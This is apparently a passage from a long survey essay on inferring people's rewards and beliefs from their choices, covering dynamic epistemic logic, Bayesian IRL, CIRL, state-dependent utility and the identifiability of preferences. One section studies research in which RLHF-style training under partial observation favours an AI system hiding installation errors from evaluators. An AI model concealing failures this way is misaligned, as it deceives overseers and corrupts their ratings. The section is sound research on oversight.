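A hypothesis under which both turns are equally good therefore survives. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, that the person is indifferent, and give each hypothesis a prior of one third. In the limit, a left turn leaves the bakery hypothesis with probability 2/3 and indifference with 1/3. A DEL observer also keeps both, but would delete indifference if the precondition required left to be strictly better, even though an indifferent person turns left half the time.

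DEL also doesn't capture that a left turn is less likely under indifference. After ten left turns, the Bayesian observer's probability of indifference has fallen to 1 in 1,025, while the DEL observer still has the same two worlds as after the first.

The softmax model's limit as β grows differs from DEL when the action is a surprise. Say the observer is sure that the café is better, by either 1 or 3, and the person turns left. DEL deletes both worlds and leaves the observer with none. A softmax observer can still update for any finite β. With equal priors and β = 1, the smaller difference gets a probability of 85 per cent, because a mistake is more likely when the options are closer in reward. This probability tends to 100 per cent as β grows. The results differ because DEL assumes a perfect chooser before updating, while we take the softmax limit after updating.

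### Adding probabilities to DEL

Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2008), in *Dynamic Update with Probabilities*, combine the two kinds of update. In ordinary DEL, an event either can or cannot happen in a given world. They give each event an *occurrence probability* in each world, written pre(w, e). The observer also has a prior probability for each world and an *observation probability* for each event, which expresses how sure they are about which event they saw. The new probability of a world-event pair is proportional to the product of the three:

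P(w, e) ∝ P(w) × pre(w, e) × P(observing e).

The occurrence probability acts as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, a parallel the paper draws with earlier work on evidence. The update now drops a pair only if its occurrence probability is 0. Ordinary product update is a special case, since every ordinary event model has a probabilistic counterpart that produces the same worlds and the same relations between them.

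The main example is a hypochondriac who reads about a disease that affects one person in 100,000. A certain gland is swollen in 97 per cent of people with the disease and in nobody without it. He feels the gland but can't tell whether it is swollen, and puts the chance at 50 per cent. Multiplying the three probabilities leaves his chance of having the disease at 1 in 100,000, because an observation that fits a swollen gland and a normal one equally well is not evidence for either.

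If an observer watches the junction through fog and the observation favours "left" over "right" by 80 to 20, the probability that the person prefers the bakery rises from 50 to 63.9 per cent, compared with 73.1 per cent on a clear day.

The observer can use the 80 per cent in more than one way. Suppose they were already 90 per cent sure that the person prefers the bakery, and so expected a left turn. The product rule combines this expectation with the glimpse through the fog, which leaves the observer 89.7 per cent sure that the person turned left and 94.1 per cent sure about the bakery. Van Benthem and colleagues discuss an alternative, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the 80 per cent is the final probability of a left turn, whatever the observer expected. The probability of the bakery is then 92.2 per cent. The product rule is right if the 80 per cent comes from the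 glimpse alone, and Jeffrey's rule is right if it already takes the observer's expectations into account.

### IRL and IRD as the same update

Bayesian IRL and IRD both fit this rule. The translation is a derivation, not a result from the papers that introduced them.

For Bayesian IRL, let each world be a reward function and each event an action in a known state. The occurrence probability is the softmax probability of the action under that reward, and the observation probability is 1 for the action the observer saw. The rule becomes

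P(reward | action) ∝ P(reward) × P(action | reward),

and the observer repeats it for each action. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also multiply the probabilities of separate actions, on the assumption that the person's policy doesn't change over time.

As in softmax choice, they make the probability of an action proportional to exp(αQ), where α measures confidence in the person's skill. But their formula for the posterior treats the normalising constant as if it were the same for every reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call this likelihood ad hoc and instead divide exp(αQ) by its sum over actions.

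Normalising over the available actions can reverse the conclusion. Suppose Ann values left at 1 and right at 0, while Ben values left at 2 and right at 3. We see one of them turn left, and each was equally likely to be the person we saw. With α = 1, the unnormalised formula gives a 73.1 per cent probability that it was Ben, because he values the left turn more than Ann does. Softmax choice gives a 73.1 per cent probability that it was Ann, because Ben values right more than left. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also put a prior on β, so the observer needn't know in advance how noisy the person's choices are.

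For IRD, each world is a possible true reward, each event is a proxy the designer could have written, and the occurrence probability is the IRD likelihood. With our two hypotheses and β = 1, reading "bakery 1, café 0" again gives the bakery a probability of 73.1 per cent, because the proxy counts only as evidence about the trip it produces. In this form, the worlds can also differ in what the designer knew. An observer unsure whether the designer had heard of the museum could keep both possibilities and update them together with the reward, whereas standard IRD takes the training environment as given.

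The logic allows only finitely many events and preconditions, so we have to replace a continuous range of rewards with a finite grid. The numbers in its formulas must also be rational. Softmax probabilities such as e/(e + 1) are irrational, so we would have to round them or extend the language before using the axioms.

### What each approach does better

DEL needs a precondition for every action in every world. At a single junction, anyone can see which turn is best, but in a town with hundreds of junctions, somebody has to solve a planning problem to find the preconditions. IRL algorithms include this planning. Ramachandran and Amir's program explores the possible rewards in small steps and keeps track of the best policy. It recalculates the policy only when a step makes another action better, and this usually takes little work. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, its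 estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's method and led to better behaviour, even though the simulated people it learned from did not always choose the best action.

The Bayesian version also explains the penalty on large rewards in Ng and Russell's rule for picking one reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for a perfect chooser whose whole policy is known, the rule picks the most probable reward under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be close to 0. The penalty therefore amounts to a belief about people, which can be debated. Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the posterior's average rather than its peak, because the posterior often has several peaks. They also prove that a robot should act on the average reward to lose as little as possible on average.

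A posterior doesn't remove the ambiguity, though, because observed choices don't change the odds between two rewards that produce the same policy.

Unlike IRL, IRD can interpret a written reward, even one written for the wrong setting, such as "museum 0" from a designer who had never heard of the museum.

DEL is the most flexible of the three in representing who knows what. Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, describe a coin on a table that neither Alice nor Bob can see properly. Bob peeks and sees heads while Alice isn't looking. The event model has three possible events, in which Bob sees heads, Bob sees tails, or nothing happens. Alice thinks it most plausible that nothing happened. After the update, Bob knows that the coin shows heads, and Alice believes that nobody knows which side it shows.

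The same model can describe an observer who watches the junction from behind a curtain. This observer knows that the person believes nobody is watching, and so can rule out that the person turned left to send a message, as the person might have done with an observer in plain view.

### Choosers who know they are being watched

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though neither is a separate goal in the game.

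Ordinary IRL is the robot's best response to a person who acts as if the robot weren't there. But acting that way isn't always best for the person, even if the robot expects it. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. The robot would conclude only that θ is at least 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, for a reward of 1, a robot running ordinary IRL infers that θ is exactly 0.5, since otherwise two of the same kind would have been better. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 in their own turn and gains 3.2 from the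 robot's. But the robot now believes θ is 0.5 rather than 0.52, so the choice that led to better help would mislead an observer who wanted to know exactly what the person prefers.

The best joint strategy for such a game exists in theory, but it assumes that the person and the robot can agree on it beforehand. Without an agreement, the robot has to form a belief about the person's goal, the person has to form a belief about the robot's belief, and so on indefinitely. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) ends this regress by assuming that the person can work out what the robot currently believes. The person then makes softmax choices that take into account what the robot will learn from them, and the robot interprets the choices on that basis.

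In one case from a simulated kitchen test, the person wants soup, but the robot's best guess is salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. The robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to signal it, so it switches to soup. A robot using standard IRL observes the same actions but never identifies the right recipe. With four recipes and β = 5, the person and robot made the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent under standard IRL. At β = 1, where the person chooses much more randomly, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent.

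These simulated people behaved exactly as the robot assumed. A person and a robot can also have more than one way to understand each other. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who has a red and a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing blue for red works well, as long as both sides expect it. The robot can't tell from the model alone which convention the person is using.

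IRD already involves this kind of reasoning, because the designer picks a proxy for a robot that will take it literally, and the observer asks why the designer picked that one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people take "some of the apples are red" to imply that not all are, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

### Mistaking an ordinary action for a lesson

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens if a robot is wrong about whether the person it observes is teaching it. A *literal* person simply pursues their goal, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions to inform the robot. In the paper's example, a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

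Suppose the grass is at first equally likely to be off limits or allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal then assigns a probability of 2/3 to the grass being off limits, while a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain of it. If the person is literal and had no objection to the grass, the second robot has ruled out the truth because of a random choice.

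Milli and Dragan prove that this is the worse way to be wrong. Write U(person, robot) for how well a pair does, for example how accurately the robot infers the reward. Then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

The proof takes one step for each inequality. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best one for a pedagogic person. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because the pedagogic person is trying to inform that robot. The literal robot is the best one for a literal person.

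Milli and Dragan checked this on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or cost two points. Some of them knew that another person would learn from their route. As predicted, treating literal people as teachers led to worse guesses about the colours than treating teachers as literal people. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed they were literal did slightly better than the one that assumed they were teaching, but the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how pedagogic they are, and found some evidence for this, but estimating how pedagogic each person was made no difference to the robot's performance.

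I think this weakens the case for the clever interpretations in the kitchen experiment, because a robot that treats every pause as a deliberate message needs to be right about what the person thinks it will notice.

### Inferring goals and beliefs together

DEL can represent people's beliefs but needs a rule for how they act. The IRL methods above have such a rule, but they assume that the person knows how the world works. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) combines logical statements about belief with Bayesian inference about behaviour.

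In their experiments, a player moves through a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be in boxes. An observer sees the player's moves but not which gem they want or what they believe about the boxes. The model covers every combination of goal, starting belief and box contents from a finite list. When the player finds a box empty, the model removes the possibility of a key in that box from the player's beliefs, much as a public announcement would. The modeled player makes softmax choices, favoring moves that seem more efficient given what they believe. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every combination.

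When someone makes a claim about the player, such as "the player thinks there might be a red key in box 2", a language model translates the sentence into a logical formula. In these formulas, believing something means giving it a probability of at least 0.75, while "might" requires at least 0.2 and "must" at least 0.95. The researchers chose these thresholds to fit people's judgments. The probability that the formula is true is then calculated from the player's moves.

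Across 20 mazes, the model's answers correlated at 0.76 with the ratings of about 200 people. The correlation fell to 0.10 when the researchers assumed that the player already knew where the keys were, and to 0.40 when they assumed that the player headed straight for the gem without planning to fetch a key. So an observer has to allow for both false beliefs and planning to judge these sentences as people do. The ratings can't show whether people were right about the player, since the model may make the same mistakes.

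In one maze, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds it empty and turns back towards box 3. People at first thought the player probably believed box 3 was empty. After the player turned back, they became less sure that the player had ever believed this, because someone who merely thought box 2 was more promising would have done the same. The model's estimates changed in the same way.

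Defining belief by a probability threshold can give a person beliefs that can't all be true. A player who knows that exactly one of four boxes contains a key, and thinks each box equally likely to contain it, gives a probability of 0.75 to each box being empty. If 0.75 meets the threshold, the player believes of every box that it is empty, and also believes that one of them isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that if people are to believe everything that follows from their beliefs taken together, only a threshold of 1 avoids such cases. That threshold would fit poorly with how people talk about belief.

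The formulas of Ying and colleagues also cover only beliefs about the maze, not beliefs about other beliefs. They can express that the player thinks box 2 is empty, but not that the player opened it to show somebody else.

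## Can preferences be told apart from beliefs?

The observer of the gem maze inferred the player's goals and beliefs together, but different combinations of goals and beliefs can fit the same moves. At our junction, someone who turned left could have preferred the bakery, or could have preferred the café but thought it was closed. *Rationalizations and Promises in Games* (van Benthem, 2006) examines how much preferences and beliefs can each explain.

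### Explaining a move in a game

Suppose Ann and Ben play a short game. Ann moves first, and Ben gets a move only if she goes right.

| Moves | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes left | 1 | 0 |
| Ann goes right, Ben goes left | 0 | 100 |
| Ann goes right, Ben goes right | 99 | 99 |

The standard way to solve such a game is *backward induction*, which starts from the last move. Ben would go left, because he would get 100 instead of 99. Ann can foresee this, so she expects 0 from going right and 1 from going left. She goes left, and they both miss out on 99.

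Now suppose we see Ann go right. Her preferences could explain this if she is so fond of Ben that she would rather he got 100 than get 1 herself. Her beliefs could also explain it if she cares only about her own payoff but expects Ben to go right too.

In van Benthem's first theorem, which is about preferences, the observer knows what Ben wants and what both players would do at every turn. Each of Ben's moves is assumed to be a best response, meaning that he couldn't do better by changing that move while both players otherwise stuck to their plans. Then, whatever Ann does, there are preferences she could have that make their play the backward-induction solution.

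The proof assigns values to Ann's outcomes, working backwards from the end of the game. At her last turns, the outcome she picks gets the highest value. If her move at an earlier turn leads to a lower value than some alternative, we add the same large number to every outcome that could follow that move. This makes the move the best one and leaves her later choices the same, because all their outcomes rise equally. In our game, adding 2 to both outcomes after a right turn changes them from 0 and 99 to 2 and 101, both greater than 1. The condition on Ben is necessary because if he planned to go right, he would get 99 instead of 100, and no preferences of Ann's could make that a backward-induction solution.

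The second theorem keeps Ann's preferences fixed and varies what she believes about Ben. Suppose she never makes a move whose best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of another move. Then there is a plan for Ben that would make her moves optimal if she expected him to follow it. In this plan, Ben steers towards the best outcome that Ann's chosen move allows, and towards something no better after any other move. We construct his responses to her later turns in the same way. If going left had been worth 100 to Ann, going right would have violated the theorem's condition, and no belief about Ben could have explained her choice.

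The last step of this proof, which van Benthem only sketches, can fail if Ann moves more than once. Suppose she can take 3 now or wait. If she waits, she can take 5 or let Ben decide whether she gets 0 or 10. She plans to take 3 now but, if she reaches the second choice, to let Ben decide. Both moves meet the condition, but letting Ben decide makes sense only if she expects 10, in which case she should wait instead of taking 3. No single belief explains the whole plan, although some preferences would. The second theorem therefore holds when Ann moves at most once in any play of the game. Seeing what she would do at several turns can rule out explanations that rely on belief alone.

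The belief may also be far-fetched, since the theorem doesn't require Ben to want to follow the plan Ann expects. In our game, she has to expect him to give up a point. Van Benthem suggests that Ben might do so to repay Ann for risking the loss of a point for the good of both. But we could equally say that Ben values returning favours, which again explains the choice by a preference.

### What bets reveal about probability

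The same problem affects the standard theory of how people choose under uncertainty. In 1954 Leonard Savage gave axioms under which a person's choices among bets seem to reveal both how likely they think each event is and how much they value each prize. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the probabilities are unique only if we also assume that a prize is worth the same to the person whichever event occurs, an assumption the choices can't confirm.

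Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, adapts an example from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. A serious illness has left a man paralysed, and he may or may not recover within a year. We want to know how likely his wife thinks recovery is. In Tsakas's calculation, she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She would lose $10,000 if he recovers and gain $90,000 if he doesn't. Let p be her probability of recovery, and let a dollar be worth g₁ to her if he recovers and g₂ if he doesn't. Her indifference then means that

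p × 10,000 × g₁ = (1 − p) × 90,000 × g₂.

She may well value money more if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. The answer depends on how much more.

| Value of a dollar if he recovers, compared with if he doesn't | Her probability of recovery | Value of a bet that pays x if he recovers and y if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 90% | 0.9x + 0.1y |
| Three times as much | 75% | 2.25x + 0.25y |
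| Nine times as much | 50% | 4.5x + 0.5y |

The formulas in the last two rows are 2.5 and 5 times the first, so all three versions of the wife rank every possible bet the same way, and we couldn't tell them apart by offering her more bets. In general, we can replace her probabilities with any others that give each event some chance, without changing how she ranks bets, as long as we adjust the value of money in each event to compensate.

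The probability we infer from someone's choices can depend on which currency we assume has a constant value to them. Suppose somebody is equally happy to win $100 if an event happens or $100 if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to them either way, they think the event has a probability of 1/2. But suppose a dollar will buy one euro if the event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. If a euro is worth the same to them either way, the same indifference implies a probability of 1/3.

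Savage admitted that the problem was serious, but told Aumann he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". The problem still matters to researchers who measure wishful thinking. A football fan who bets heavily on their own team may be overconfident, or may enjoy spending money more after a win.

### Getting the belief back

One remedy is to ask about imaginary situations. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) supplement a person's actual preferences with their preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution, and require the two to be consistent. For example, we could ask the wife to imagine that her husband has an even chance of recovering. If she would then be equally happy with $100 if he recovers or $300 if he doesn't, a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. Her real insurance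 choice then implies a probability of 75 per cent.

But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the answer may change with the hypothetical probability, which is chosen arbitrarily. If we had asked her to imagine a 60 per cent chance, we might not have got 75. A different system by Karni and Schmeidler, which *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises, avoids this problem. In it, the person also ranks lotteries over combinations of events and prizes, such as "he recovers and you get $100", and these rankings must agree with their ordinary bets within each event. The observer still has to trust what people say they would choose in a situation they aren't in.

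Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 to study people who can influence the event. Suppose the wife's care affects her husband's recovery, and she adjusts it to what she stands to win, so that recovery has a probability of 0.6 under one bet and 0.8 under another. To explain her choices by different beliefs, we would have to multiply the probability of recovery by some number a and the probability of no recovery by some number b, using the same two numbers for both bets. The new probabilities must add up to 1 each time:

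0.6a + 0.4b = 1 and 0.8a + 0.2b = 1.

The only solution is a = b = 1, so no other beliefs fit. Baccelli proves this more generally for cases where the number of linearly independent probability distributions equals the number of possible events. The proof assumes that influencing the event puts no extra burden on the person and that the bet doesn't change how much they value money in each event. The wife doesn't meet the first assumption, because nursing a paralysed husband is a burden.

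Baccelli also argues that beliefs can sometimes be identified even when a person can't influence the event, contrary to the common view. Some people may judge each bet by the most pessimistic of several probabilities they consider possible. The probability they act on then changes from bet to bet, as it did when the wife could affect the outcome, and under the same assumptions this can be enough to identify their beliefs. Bets on the event alone still don't identify the beliefs of somebody who maximises ordinary expected utility and can't influence the event.

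Tsakas instead asks about a second event, the *proxy*. Suppose the husband is in a trial where he has an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo, and his wife knows this. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he took. Bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers therefore show how likely she thinks it is that he took the drug, given that he recovers. Say this is 60 per cent, and the same kind of bet gives 20 per cent if he doesn't recover. Since the overall chance of the drug is 50 per cent,

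0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5,

and her probability of recovery is p = 0.75. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery on the placebo is 0.4 × 0.75/0.5 = 60 per cent, which is what she would have believed without the trial.

This works only if she thinks the drug makes a difference. If she didn't, both kinds of bet would give 50 per cent and the equation would hold for any p. She must also be indifferent to the drug itself, for example because it has no side effects. Her indifference is still an assumption about what she wants, but it is much easier to defend than assuming she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

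### Rewards, beliefs and patience

When people choose over time, the observer may also not know how patient they are. Suppose a softmax chooser with a temperature of 1 turns left on 73.1 per cent of mornings, so turning left is worth 1 more than turning right. The only thing they care about is bread, which they get one step after reaching the bakery road. They believe that the left-hand road leads to the bakery with probability q and otherwise to the café, and that the right-hand road always leads to the café. If bread is worth R and the discount factor is γ, the difference in value is γqR. These three people turn left equally often:

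| What the chooser is like | Discount factor γ | Believed chance of reaching the bakery q | Value of bread R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and sure of the way | 0.9 | 100% | 1.11 |
| Impatient | 0.5 | 100% | 2 |
| Unsure of the way | 0.9 | 50% | 2.22 |

Without further restrictions, an observer can't recover the reward, the believed transition probabilities and the discount factor from a policy. Rawat and Rust credit this general result to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others.

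Economists usually fix the beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then count how often the left-hand road leads to the bakery. Many studies also take the discount factor as given, but in 2020 Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed that it can be recovered if expectations are rational and rewards meet certain restrictions. At our junction, an observer who knew that q was 1 and bread was worth 2 could work out that γ was 0.5. Rawat and Rust also mention a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues, who showed that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both rewards and discount factors.

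Rational expectations is a strong assumption. If the person doesn't go to the café because they wrongly believe it has closed, an observer who assumes they know it is open will conclude that they don't like it.

Sometimes the observer can assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust report that Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. It is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the players' choices then reveal how they think each serve direction affects their chances. Everyday choices with such an obvious goal are harder to find.

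### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers a person's tastes and beliefs together, along with how easily the person gives in to temptation. In the model, people make softmax choices but may have false beliefs. They may also discount a reward d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), which makes nearby rewards especially attractive. Someone who discounts this way might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

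In one scenario, a walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to the start, so a simple wish for doughnuts doesn't explain the route. The walker may have set out for the café without foreseeing the temptation. In a second scenario, the walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, perhaps because they foresaw the temptation.

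If the second route also passes a closed noodle shop, the walker may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model keeps both explanations and connects the walker's beliefs to their tastes. If the walker was sure the noodle shop was open, they probably like noodles a lot. If they knew it was closed, we learn nothing from the route about whether they like noodles.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's own. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew all about the shops, and saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second experiment, 71 people had neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences now did better than temptation, in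 both the model and the participants' answers. Temptation explains the first route only if the café's appeal falls within a narrow range, where it is strong enough for the walker to set out for the café but too weak to keep them walking there.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the walker choose doughnuts twice and the vegetarian café once, taking the long way round to reach it. The model gave a probability of 59 per cent that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of people's answers agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. A model that left out temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. Because the walkers were invented, the experiments can show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either gets real preferences right. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment.

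### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

When people train an AI system by comparing examples of its behaviour, the choosers are the evaluators, and the relevant beliefs are about what the system did. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of that behaviour.

In an adapted version of the paper's main example, an AI system has installed a driver and can now stop or try to install a second program. The evaluator sees only a log. For the evaluator, a failed installation is 5 points worse than stopping if the error message is visible, and 10 points worse if it is hidden, because then nobody knows there is something to fix. The log looks the same after a hidden failure as after stopping.

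Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such a log conceals a failure. They then value the log at 0.2 × (−10) = −2, which is better than the −5 for a visible failure. If the developers treat the evaluator's comparisons as judgments of what really happened, training will favour hiding errors.

If the evaluator is more suspicious, at 60 per cent, the clean log is worth −6, so the system no longer gains by hiding a failure. But stopping produces the same log and also gets −6, so training favours attempting the installation with visible errors, even if it is so likely to fail that the system should have stopped.

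Lang and colleagues define two problems. In *deceptive inflation*, a system gets ratings at least as good as another's while causing evaluators to overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, a system does worse than another by the evaluators' own standards but causes them to underestimate it less. They prove that if what happened fully determines the log, and training on the comparisons doesn't lead to the best behaviour, the resulting behaviour must show at least one of these problems relative to the best behaviour.

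Developers who knew what evaluators believed could interpret the comparisons better. Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators choose between logs by softmax, based on the return they expect given what each log might conceal. With unlimited comparisons, the developers learn these expected returns up to a constant. They still can't distinguish two return functions whose difference averages to zero for every log under the evaluators' beliefs. But a return must be a sum of rewards for individual states, and the same states occur in many runs, which rules out some of these differences.

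Sometimes knowing the evaluator's beliefs removes the ambiguity completely. In a second example, the log after installing Python looks the same whether the system then stopped or quietly installed another package. Other runs, whose logs have only one explanation, determine the value of stopping. The developers also know the average value the evaluator assigns to the ambiguous log and how likely the evaluator thinks each explanation is, so they can work out the value of the quiet installation. When no ambiguity is left, small errors in the developers' model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

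Some ambiguity remains in the first example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the command would have hidden an error. Suppose the evaluator values this log at 10 and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the command would have hidden an error. Success might be worth 10 with either kind of command, or it might be worth 5 with an ordinary command and 30 with one that hides errors, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10. A developer who inferred the second pair of values could end up training the system to hide errors.

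### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that evaluators think in terms of features, which is more realistic than supposing that they assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log. They cite an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If we know that an evaluator believed this, we can treat their approval as evidence that they value grasping the ball, not placing a hand in front of it.

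In one model, each feature has a weight, and the evaluator's rating is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. The true return is the same sum using the features that are really present. Suppose the evaluator is rating computer code, and the features are whether it contains a security hole, has syntax errors, is simple and does its job. If the evaluator never notices a security hole, the ratings are consistent with any weight on that feature, so the developers might infer a return function that rewards security holes.

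Rating one more piece of code can solve this. Suppose the evaluator gives 3 to code that they believe does its job and has no other feature, although it also contains a hole they missed. They then give −7 to code that does its job but has a hole they notice. The difference shows that a hole has a weight of −10, so the first piece of code is worth 3 − 10 = −7 to them. The evaluator's mistake does no harm here because the developers know about it. Otherwise, they would have concluded from the first rating that a hole could be harmless.

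More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the return is unambiguous if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of the features that evaluators believe they see. Knowledge about an evaluator's weights for the features can make up for missing ratings. In another example, a child rates stories but never sees a scary one. If we know that the child's weight for scariness is always the opposite of the weight for moral lessons, ratings of stories with moral lessons are enough to determine both weights.

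The developers still need to know the evaluator's beliefs, which may be as hard to find out as the evaluator's values. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a broader model, as long as it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model can. A broader model can leave more ambiguity than the true one, but if it leaves none, the developers will infer the right returns without knowing exactly which features the evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré suggest that such models could come from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain the concepts that people use. The proposal is preliminary and requires the AI model to be able to represent what evaluators mistakenly believe as well as what really happened.

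## Can a reward be inferred when the chooser's errors are unknown?

Developers can correct for an evaluator's mistake if they know what it is, but often they won't know. Suppose the person at our junction would enjoy the café more than the bakery but turns left toward the bakery every morning out of habit. An observer who assumes perfect choice will conclude that they prefer the bakery. An observer who allows for mistakes has to use the same left turns to work out both what the person wants and how they go wrong.

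Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't settle this, even for an observer who prefers simple explanations. The argument has five steps:

1. A person's behaviour comes from applying a *planner* to a reward function. The planner includes all their biases and mistakes.
2. The observer sees only the behaviour.
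3. Every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. (They prove this.)
4. Some pairs with a badly wrong reward are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits. (They prove this too, for programming languages they consider reasonable.)
5. The pair that people would find reasonable is more complicated. (They argue for this without proving it.)

If all five are right, the observer needs assumptions about people that no amount of watching can supply.

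### Explanations that fit anyone

A planner p maps a reward R to a policy. The pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π when p(R) = π. Any reward can be part of such a pair, because the planner might return π for every reward.

A helper who can't infer the reward can't guarantee low *regret*, which is how much less a policy earns than the best policy would have. Suppose a robot runs errands at the junction, where each turn could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst possible regret is 2, for taking a turn worth −1 when the other is worth 1. If the robot goes left with probability q, its regret is 2q when left is worth −1 and right is worth 1, and 2(1 − q) when the values are swapped. One of these is always at least 1. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general version of this result, that whatever a machine does, its regret under some reward is at least half the worst possible.

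Three of the pairs that fit are *degenerate*, meaning we can build them from any behaviour. The table below shows them at the junction, with the true explanation in the last row.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Go left |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Go right |
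| Does what this person does, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Mostly sensible, but turns left here out of habit | 0 | 1 | Go right |

The first reward function also gives 1 for walking home and for everything else the person ever does. A robot that maximised it would copy the person, including their mistakes. The second describes someone who hates everything they do and always fails to avoid it, and the third describes someone who wants nothing.

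Observing the person in other environments doesn't help here, although it can remove potential shaping. Suppose the town opens a third road and the person takes it. The observer can add this choice to the record and rebuild all three pairs, so that the first person now gets 1 for taking the new road. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more observation would add nothing.

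### Why simplicity may not help

Scientists often reject contrived explanations because they are complicated. Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A list of a thousand left turns has low complexity because a short program can print "left" a thousand times. The shortest program that prints a list of a thousand coin tosses is usually about as long as the list.

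The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits. Its program contains everything needed to work out the behaviour, since applying p to R gives π. A few more instructions turn π into a degenerate pair, for example "give 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, then take the action with the highest reward". So

complexity of the degenerate pair ≤ complexity of the simplest pair that fits + c,

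where c is the length of the extra instructions.

A similar argument applies to the opposite of any reward. If we put a minus sign in front of R and have the planner reverse the sign before using it, the behaviour stays the same. The two planner-reward pairs therefore differ in complexity by at most c, even though their rewards are opposites.

Complexity depends on the programming language, and for any given pair, somebody could design a language in which its description is one symbol long. The theorem therefore covers only languages in which the extra instructions are short.

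But even a small c can matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that is 10 bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. The fifth step of the argument is necessary because a preference for simplicity might still select the reasonable pair if that pair were the shortest.

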